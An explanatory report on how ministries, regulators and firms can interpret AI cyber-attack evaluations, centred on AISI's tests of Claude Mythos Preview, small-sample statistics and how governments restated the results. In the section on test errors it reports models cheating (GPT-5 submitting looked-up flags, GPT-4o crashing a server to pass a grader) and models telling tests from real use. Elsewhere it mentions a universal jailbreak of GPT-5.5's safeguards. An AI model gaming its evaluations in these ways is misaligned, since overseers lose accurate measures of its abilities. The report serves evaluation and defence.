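# How ministries, regulators and firms should use AI cyber evaluations when they make decisions

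## What a cyber evaluation measures and who has to use it

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Evaluators connect the model to a target, give it a goal such as taking over a server, and record how far it gets without help. The result is usually a percentage or a count of steps. A ministry, regulator or firm then has to decide whether that result justifies changing anything. The number alone is seldom enough to decide this, because it describes how one model performed on a target built for the test, while the decision concerns attackers and working networks.

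### Who tests and who reads

Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has tracked how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce.

Laboratories test their own models too, chiefly to learn whether a new one has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the laboratory has promised stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a goal. Outside firms do some of this testing. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular ran three sets of tests on an OpenAI model and published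 the scores. Irregular thanks OpenAI in the write-up for the depth of testing it allowed, which shows that the laboratory controls an outside tester's access.

Most of the people who must act on the results could not repeat the tests, and some cannot even get the model. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. CISA, the agency that helps to protect US civilian networks, did not have access. A central bank or a hospital group is even further from the testing and depends on what the testers publish or on somebody's summary of it, such as the explainer on AISI's tests of that model from Stephenson Harwood, a law firm. These readers are under some pressure to respond. *AI models crack AISI's hardened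 cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported in December that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, had urged them to revisit their risk assessments after a new AISI result.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the model connects to a vulnerable server on which the evaluators have hidden a string of characters, the flag. To reach it, the model has to find a flaw in the system (a vulnerability) and then a working way to take advantage of it (an exploit). *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's cyber team, explains that the format is practical because a program can grade an attempt by checking whether the string matches, and AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. The institute's suite has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to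 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart), cryptography and attacks on websites.

Ghanem acknowledged several shortcomings. The targets are mostly Linux servers, whereas company networks run a good deal of Windows. Each task involves at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, with few false trails. Hardly any task includes a monitoring system that could catch the intruder, and Ghanem said the ability to avoid detection is probably the first thing worth checking.

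A cyber range addresses some of these complaints. It is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. The best-documented example is AISI's "The Last Ones", which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used in a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The range has about 20 machines on four subnets and an attack path of 32 steps. The evaluators estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. It gives two scores, the average number of steps completed and the number of complete takeovers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026.

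In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network (known as assumed compromise), so a good score is not evidence that the model could have broken in from outside. The steps also come in order, so a model that gets stuck early is not tested on the later ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model failed on a range built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

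Evaluators have recently begun to test models on systems without deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. AISI's Zero Energy range, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately built route to a takeover.

### The settings that move a score

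The same model can score very differently on the same target depending on choices the evaluators make. The choice with the best evidence is the token budget, the most text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the study's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. An average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. When evaluators set a low budget, then, it is usually because they need to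 run hundreds of attempts, which a determined attacker with one target does not need to do.

The token budget also affects how quickly models seem to improve. AISI tracks improvement with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reran the estimate for the past year's models at 50 million tokens and found a trend about 60% steeper. The horizon of the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. If the success rate is still climbing when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do against that target.

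A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. AISI's high-budget runs, for instance, relied on a tool that compresses the model's record of its own work so that the model can keep going. The study with Irregular could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, so a score measures the two together.

Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how the evaluators count them. On one Irregular suite, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is more relevant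 to a defender if an intruder can retry unnoticed, while the average success rate is more relevant if the intruder would lose access at the first alarm. Small samples also make results uncertain. Kimi K3's one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark built from several ranges, also found that results varied widely from run to run.

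Safeguards are the refusals and filters meant to stop the public version of a model from helping with an attack. Evaluators switch safeguards off when they want to measure the limit of a model's ability, as AISI and CAISI did with the US models they compared with Kimi K3. The score then applies to a version that ordinary customers cannot use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the distinction between the tested and public versions mattered little for that model.

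An active defender, a person or system that watches for the attack and responds while it is under way, may matter most. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking model on several simulated networks, first alone and then against defending models that hardened the machines and hunted for the intruder. Without defenders, the attacker achieved 41–100% of its objectives, depending on the network; with them, the reported range was 0–55%. On one military-style network, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The size of the drop should be treated with some caution, because the most effective arrangement on one set of networks gave the defender full administrative control of every machine, and most of the paper's authors work at Alias Robotics, whose own model was one of the defenders. On a simulated company network, that model detected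 the attacker ten times faster than a larger model had, but it then locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

### From a score to a loss

Three words need fixed meanings here, since published accounts often slide from one to another. Capability is what a model can do under stated test conditions. Uplift is how much better a given attacker does with the model than with the other tools available. Risk is the probability of a harmful event for a given organisation, taken together with the size of the loss. A test measures capability. To get from there to risk, a reader has to accept five claims in turn:

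1. The model succeeds in the test.
2. A real attacker can obtain the model, in a form that will do the work.
3. The attacker does better with the model than without it.
4. The attack works on this organisation's systems.
5. The organisation suffers a loss as a result.

The test is direct evidence for the model's success, within its settings, and for little else on the list.

Whether an attacker can obtain the model depends mostly on how the developer releases it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, noted that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models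 released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a result on a restricted model gives defenders about half a year's notice. The notice could be shorter because safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, and AISI announced an automated method for getting past the strongest of them in February.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison that neither kind of test includes. A skilled crew could presumably take over The Last Ones in a few working days without AI, so a model that finishes the range saves them time. The same model would let a novice do something they otherwise couldn't, but its score is the same in both cases. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet.

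A range offers partial evidence of whether an attack would work on a particular organisation's systems, and that evidence is stronger the more closely the range resembles them. AISI said in April that Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones showed only that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had given it access to the network. A firm with unpatched servers and nobody reading the logs can apply that finding more or less as written, but a bank with round-the-clock monitoring can apply it only to any suppliers that fit the description. A range doesn't measure the loss from an attack, because it ends when the model controls the network. The organisation has to find out for itself how long the business would stay shut and whether its backups would restore.

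A firm cannot read its expected loss from a model's evaluation score. Let N be the number of serious attacks on the firm in a year, a the share in which the attacker uses the model, s₁ and s₀ the chances that an attack succeeds with and without the model, and L the average cost of a successful attack. With N held fixed, the model adds N × a × (s₁ − s₀) × L to the firm's expected yearly loss. In an invented example, a firm faces 20 attacks a year, attackers use the model in a quarter of them, the model raises their success rate from 3% to 4%, and a successful attack costs £500,000. The added loss is £25,000 a year. A score of 60% on a cyber range is not a term in this formula; it is evidence about s₁, and only for a network like the range. The model may also make attacks cheap enough to raise N, which no test of this kind measures. A firm that a single bad breach could close should consider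 the worst case as well as the average.

### How a test can err in both directions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, concluded that results from controlled settings give "only limited insight into real-world attack potential". The report came out in February, before any model had finished The Last Ones, so its account of what models can do is now dated, but its explanation of why tests mislead still holds.

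Tests overstate the danger when the target is easier than the real thing. The Last Ones was built with a way in, and it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Tests on real software can also be too easy. GPT-6 Astra broke into the script-running part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally confines such a break-in. A complete attack would have needed a second exploit to escape it. Bengio and colleagues add that skill at finding flaws in source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see, and that a model may have seen the test questions during training. Models can also score by cheating. In 2025 CAISI searched its own records and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up published solutions to old competition tasks and submitted the flags. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a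 server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead it flooded the server with random data until it went down, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Successful cheating was fairly rare in most of CAISI's tests, but AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations.

Tests understate the danger when evaluators fail to draw out what the model can do, as happens with a small budget or a weak scaffold. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outsiders who built better scaffolds and got more out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. A test without human help can also record a failure at a step that any competent criminal could complete for the model by typing one command. They also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, in which case a dangerous ability might not show up in the test.

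One result can contain both errors. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts may understate the model's ability, since the evaluators stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and it probably overstates how often the model would succeed against a company with a working security team. Nobody knows the size of either error well enough to subtract one from the other. Which error matters more depends on the decision. A laboratory or ministry asking whether a model falls safely below a threshold should worry most that the test understated the model's ability, while a firm asking whether its own monitored network would survive an attack should worry first about how poorly defended the test target was.

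## The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to about 50 partner organisations, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had models of similar ability. AISI published its cyber evaluation on 13 April, the same week that UK ministers wrote an open letter to businesses about AI and cyber security. AISI was careful about the evaluation's limits, but it tested only one version of the model, and Anthropic's partners seem to have had a stronger one by then.

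### The April results

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the hardest tier of capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI labels "expert". These tasks usually require ten or more years of security experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and no model had completed one before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs for each model, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

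The Last Ones, the 32-step range, tests whether a model can combine such skills. The attacker starts with no login details. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and reach a protected database. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* (2026), says that AISI's ranges feature outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, all common in real companies. It also says that an expert would need "over 10 hours" for the simulation, while AISI estimates 20, so the comparison with human effort is rough.

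Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished, though Point Estimate notes that its best attempt reached 28. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have ended at about step 18 on average, a little past halfway.

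Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the same number of attempts and token limit, so the comparison with them is fair. Several older models had only five attempts at the full limit, and the oldest, such as GPT-4o, stopped at 10 million tokens.

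Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's range built around industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The failure therefore gives operators of power stations or water works no reassurance about their control equipment. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

### What AISI concluded and what it left open

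AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside. This is a lower bound, because the model might have done better with a larger budget. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not show whether the model would still have reached the database if it had needed to avoid detection.

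AISI's advice accompanying the results matched this conclusion. It told organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for protection against common attacks. A small firm could use the test to justify all of this, because such measures remove the weaknesses in The Last Ones.

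Some reports of the test omitted some of its limits. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported the scores accurately and mentioned the controlled conditions, but did not mention the absence of defenders. The word "unprecedented" in its headline does not appear in AISI's post. Point Estimate collected stronger claims, including one by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth", and replied that AISI's results did not support them. That is correct, but the results do not refute those claims either, because AISI had not tested the model on well-defended computers. The claims drew on other evidence, mainly flaws that Anthropic said the model had found in real software.

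### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts is a success rate of 30% in the test. The underlying rate, the one that would emerge over thousands of attempts, could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n attempts, the limits of the 95% interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

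For p = 0.3 and n = 10, the limits are about 11% and 60%. The interval contains every underlying rate for which a result of 30% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and so would not be very surprising. Other standard methods move the limits by a few points. The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is a bad choice for samples this small. If a model fails all ten attempts, the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of success. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 28%.

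AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the same range later in April and a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The table gives the interval for each result as first published.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

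Some conclusions hold wherever the true rate lies in the interval. AISI's main conclusion requires only that a model can carry out a complete takeover, and a single success shows that it can. The advice about updates and logs also holds at either end of the interval, because an attacker who can retry does not need a high success rate.

Comparing models takes more data. If Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 were equally good at the range and three of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten. The completions are therefore only modest evidence that it was the better model. The six-step gap between the averages strengthens the case, but AISI shows the variation between attempts only as a shaded band on a chart.

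Ranking models with confidence would require a much larger test. Evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI acknowledged in its earlier study of token budgets that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. The interval also covers only chance variation across repeated attempts on this one range, not the difference between the range and a real company's network, which could easily be a larger source of error.

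### The comparison with GPT-5.5

On 30 April, 17 days after the Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and, like Mythos Preview, averaged about 22 steps. It also failed on Cooling Tower in the office part of the network, as Mythos Preview had. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this to mean that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder went further and suggested that Anthropic had not needed to restrict Mythos Preview's release.

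Ten attempts per model are too few to show that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview. With five completions in total, one model had to be ahead by at least one. The data are compatible with a true completion rate for GPT-5.5 anywhere from about 44 percentage points below Mythos Preview's to about 26 points above it. A fair summary of the range results is that AISI found no clear difference between the models.

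AISI gave both models the same number of tokens, but Point Estimate put GPT-5.5's price per token at between a fifth and a quarter of Mythos Preview's. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore get more from GPT-5.5, even if Mythos Preview were somewhat better with the same number of tokens.

For most organisations, GPT-5.5's availability mattered more than the ranking. Customers could already use it in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Firms that had hoped Anthropic's restrictions would keep this level of ability from attackers for many months had to reconsider within three weeks.

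The expert capture-the-flag scores were also close, at 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder correctly said that this gap was within the margin of error. But AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks in its April post, and neither The Decoder nor AISI's May update explains the change. AISI may have run the model again, changed some of the tasks or corrected the grading. It does change the task suite over time, which had 95 tasks when AISI reported on GPT-5.5 and 96 by July.

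The two scores for Mythos Preview, 68.6% and 73%, appear to be only five attempts apart. AISI's chart also gave GPT-5.4 a score of 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 48.6%, and all four scores in the chart fit a set of 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts in total. Mythos Preview would then have succeeded 72 times and GPT-5.5 75 times, while a score of 73% would mean 77 successes. The difference doesn't change what a defender should do, but it does reverse the ranking, since Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 at 73% and behind it at 68.6%. A reader who took one score from each post would get the order wrong, or at least get one that the evidence doesn't establish. The gap of about 16 points between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

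### The newer checkpoint

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The April statement that Mythos Preview could not finish it was out of date a month later.

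The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions with nine completions between them would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that every other model failed to complete that range in ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would come out this far ahead over both ranges combined only about 3% of the time. The newer version was probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

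The model may have improved before AISI published its April evaluation. AISI described its April work as "pre-deployment testing" and said that it received the newer checkpoint after publishing that work. According to Epoch AI, AISI's later tests used the version that Anthropic had already given to its partners on 7 April, while some of the early test results came from a weaker internal version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that partners had the stronger version. If that is right, the evaluation published on 13 April described a weaker model than the one already in use outside Anthropic. Readers could not have known this, because AISI's April post does not identify the checkpoint.

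The mix-up affected the debate over how exceptional the model was. Before the May update, Point Estimate pooled several cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the existing trend and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes much of the confusion to people comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker version. It adds that several tests available in April could not separate the best models because both already scored close to the maximum.

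Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the version that partners used because it includes harder tests that came out later, but its 90% interval is still wide, from 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks also measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found the evidence much less clear on whether Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at discovering flaws. A software company deciding how many new bug reports to prepare for would care most about discovery, so it should not rely on the seven-month figure for that decision.

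The count for GPT-5.5 also changed in May, from two completions in ten to three, and AISI did not explain why in its update. The Decoder describes the accompanying chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", a name for a separate security version of the model, whereas AISI's text says GPT-5.5. The extra completion may come from a new set of attempts, a different version or something else. One completion is too small a difference to matter for the comparison, but this is another case in which readers cannot tell from a model's name exactly what AISI tested.

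By 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was citing AISI as reporting that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges. This is true of the newer checkpoint, but Anthropic mentioned neither the checkpoint nor the number of attempts. A board member who read AISI's April post and Anthropic's update would have read in the first that Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower and in the second that it solved it. The two reports make sense only to a reader who knows that at least two versions were called "Mythos Preview".

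In the May update, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, using only 2.5 million tokens. Each task would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could therefore no longer tell how long a task had to be before the model began to fail. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cited a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years were reaching their limits within months.

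The Last Ones became outdated almost as quickly. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, according to UK AISI / CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, and the most reliable did so in seven of ten attempts. Finishing the range no longer distinguished Mythos Preview from models that ordinary customers could buy, and AISI moved to harder ranges, including the one it reported on in December.

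## How government bodies restated the Mythos result

Most organisations probably learned of AISI's April result from a summary, and public authorities wrote three of them. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* on 15 April, two days after AISI published its evaluation. Liz Kendall was the UK technology secretary, whose department runs AISI, and Dan Jarvis was the security minister. Black (2026) wrote to operators of essential services in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* on 21 April, on behalf of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises Australian organisations on cyber security, published an update on 30 April. All three described the same test but gave different impressions of how much had changed.

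### Three descriptions of one model

AISI had called Mythos Preview "a step up" over earlier models. It reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Anyone summarising the result in one word therefore had to favour one finding over the other.

In their letter, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. "Substantially" was their word, but it fits the range results, because no earlier model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. They did not mention that the simulated network had no defenders or that the attacker started inside it. A bank with round-the-clock monitoring could not have learned from the letter that AISI had not tested Mythos on a network like its own.

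Six days later, Black told operators that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities" than any it had previously assessed. AISI's post does not contain that phrase either. Black's sentence has much the same structure as the one in the ministers' letter, which Black cites, so Ofcom may have started from the ministers' wording and toned it down. But in the next sentence, Black called the result "a clear escalation in capability". The two descriptions are consistent if "incrementally" refers to exploiting single flaws and "escalation" to whole attacks, but Black did not mention the ranges, so operators would have had to work this out from AISI's post.

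The Australian description was the most accurate of the three on this point. ASD said the model was not "dramatically more capable" on individual tasks but was the first to chain them into a complete attack. It also reported that the test environments lacked active defenders, endpoint detection (software that watches each machine for signs of an attack) and alerting. But ASD left out the attacker's starting access, and its phrase "end‑to‑end intrusion" could suggest the model had broken in from outside. It also called the result an "uplift", which AISI had not measured.

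Later evidence fits "substantially" better than "incrementally". In July, AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

### The Australian inference about segmented networks

ASD also wrote that the model often failed to progress and "required additional prompted guidance" where "segmentation or more complex environments were introduced", particularly between office IT and industrial equipment. Segmentation means dividing a network and restricting traffic between the parts, so that an intruder on an office computer cannot easily reach the machines that run a pump or a turbine. ASD took the model's difficulties as evidence that existing controls, properly implemented, still slow attackers who use AI.

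The failure must be the one on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, since that was the only range in AISI's post that the model never completed. But AISI's two ranges differ in their equipment and number of steps, among other things. To isolate the effect of segmentation, AISI would have had to run the same attack on the same network with and without the barriers. The model also completed the other range, The Last Ones, even though it was divided into four subnets. Subnets alone don't make a network well segmented, however, because the rules on traffic between them matter too.

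AISI had also warned that the failure did not show that the model was weak on industrial systems. The model got stuck in the IT sections, and if it never reached the boundary with the industrial equipment, the test does not show whether that boundary would have held. ASD would have a better case if the model had got stuck at the last step before the boundary, but AISI did not report where in the IT sections it stopped.

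The remark about prompted guidance has no basis in AISI's post, which describes the model as working autonomously and mentions no human help during the attempts. AISI described its ranges in an earlier paper, but that paper predates the Mythos Preview results, so any human prompting in it would presumably concern older models. ASD works closely with its British counterparts and may have seen unpublished results. If so, it should have told readers, who could not find the evidence themselves.

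ASD's general conclusion about existing controls goes even further beyond the evidence. The ranges had no defenders or detection software, as ASD itself had just pointed out, so the model's failure cannot show that those controls work. Better evidence comes from the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which defending models sharply reduced an attacker's success on most of the networks.

A weaker version of the Australian reading was reasonable in April. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn accepted that the test could not show how well the model could attack industrial systems, but took the failure as a sign that it lacked some of the skills needed to get through complex networks. That is fair for one version of the model on one range, but it does not generalise far, since the same version had completed a 32-step attack on the other range.

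AISI's warning was not hard to pass on, and CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* repeated it accurately but made a different mistake. AISI labels its easier tasks "technical non-expert" and "apprentice". CyberScoop took the model's scores on these tasks to mean that it had made people at those levels better at hacking, but AISI had not tested any people.

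Two weeks after the Australian update, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates AISI's announcement to Wednesday 13 May. ASD had last revised its page on 8 May, so its inference stayed on the page after the newer result had superseded the failure it was based on. If Epoch AI is right that Anthropic's partners already had the stronger version in April, that failure was already out of date when ASD published the inference.

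In the retest, the newer version still failed in seven of ten attempts, so the result does not show that segmentation is useless. Even a barrier that only delays an intruder is valuable if somebody is watching. An operator of industrial equipment should therefore keep its barriers and have them tested, but should not cite AISI's April result as evidence that they would hold.

### What doubles every four months

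Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses that, in AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". They did not explain what doubling meant, so a reader could easily take it to mean twice as many attacks or twice as much damage.

The doubling refers to the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

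The ministers' "eight months" comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used a 50% success rate and called the figure an estimated upper bound, so the actual doubling time could already have been shorter. AISI added that the report was not a forecast. AISI is partly responsible for the loose wording, because it began the executive summary by writing that "performance in some areas" is doubling every eight months and only later specified that it meant the length of cyber tasks.

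The "four months" doubling time is harder to trace. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview contains no doubling time. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) credited the figure to AISI's "latest report", but the trends report gives eight months. AISI made a newer estimate internally in February but published it only in May. That estimate was 4.7 months, which rounds to five, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0.

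One published estimate does match the figure in the ministers' letter. In a footnote to its May post, AISI estimated a doubling time from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures the same kind of trend for software engineering, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The ministers may have relied on that calculation, or on an unpublished AISI estimate that included Mythos Preview. The government updated the web version of the letter on 22 April but kept the figure and still gave no source for it.

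The table compares these figures with an independent estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the estimate.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Length of cyber task, at 50% or 80% success | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
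| AISI, February 2026 | Length of cyber task, at 80% success | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | "Frontier model capabilities" | 4 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, from METR's results without Mythos Preview | Length of software task, at 80% success | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| AISI, from METR's results with Mythos Preview | Length of software task, at 80% success | 4 months | 8-fold |
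| Lyptus Research, trend since 2024 | Length of offensive cyber task, at 50% success | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

A task length of 16 minutes would grow to about 94 minutes after a year at AISI's rate, and to 128 minutes at the ministers' rate. After two years, it would be about 34 times the starting length at AISI's rate and 64 times at the ministers' rate. The difference matters for planning several years ahead, but it would not change any firm's choice of security measures this quarter.

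The ministers' figure may even have been closer to the pace in spring. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the February trend predicted, although AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. AISI's later rerun with more tokens also produced a steeper curve.

The comparison with "previously" is between estimates for different periods. The trends report described growth from early 2023, while the February estimate used only models released since late 2024. Changing the starting date can change the estimate a good deal. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it measured from 2019 and 5.7 months when it measured from 2024. On this evidence, progress did speed up, but part of the fall in doubling time from eight months to four could come from the choice of period.

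These figures do not count attacks or measure harm. The chance of a breach also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose an attack on one firm's network would take an expert an hour. A model that can already manage two-hour tasks gains little against that firm when its limit rises to four hours. If the attack would take an expert three hours, the same increase could let the model succeed where it would have failed before. This example is simplified, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly.

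Others often repeated the claim without the definition. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* gave the four-month figure without saying what was doubling. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) correctly said that the figure referred to the length of cyber tasks, but then treated it as the speed of "AI software capability" in general and compared it with Moore's law. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers can count, while AISI's trend is a statistical estimate from one set of security tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more.

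### The advice that came with each description

| Source | Description of the model | Limits of the test mentioned | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis | "Substantially more capable" | None | Discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse the response to an incident, obtain Cyber Essentials, follow NCSC advice and join its Early Warning service |
| Black | "Incrementally more capable" and "a clear escalation" | None | Assess the risks from frontier AI, take measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework and follow NCSC advice |
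| ASD | Uplift "with limits" | No active defenders, endpoint detection or alerting | Review controls, reduce exposure, patch promptly, restrict movement inside networks, rehearse the response to an incident and use AI to find flaws |

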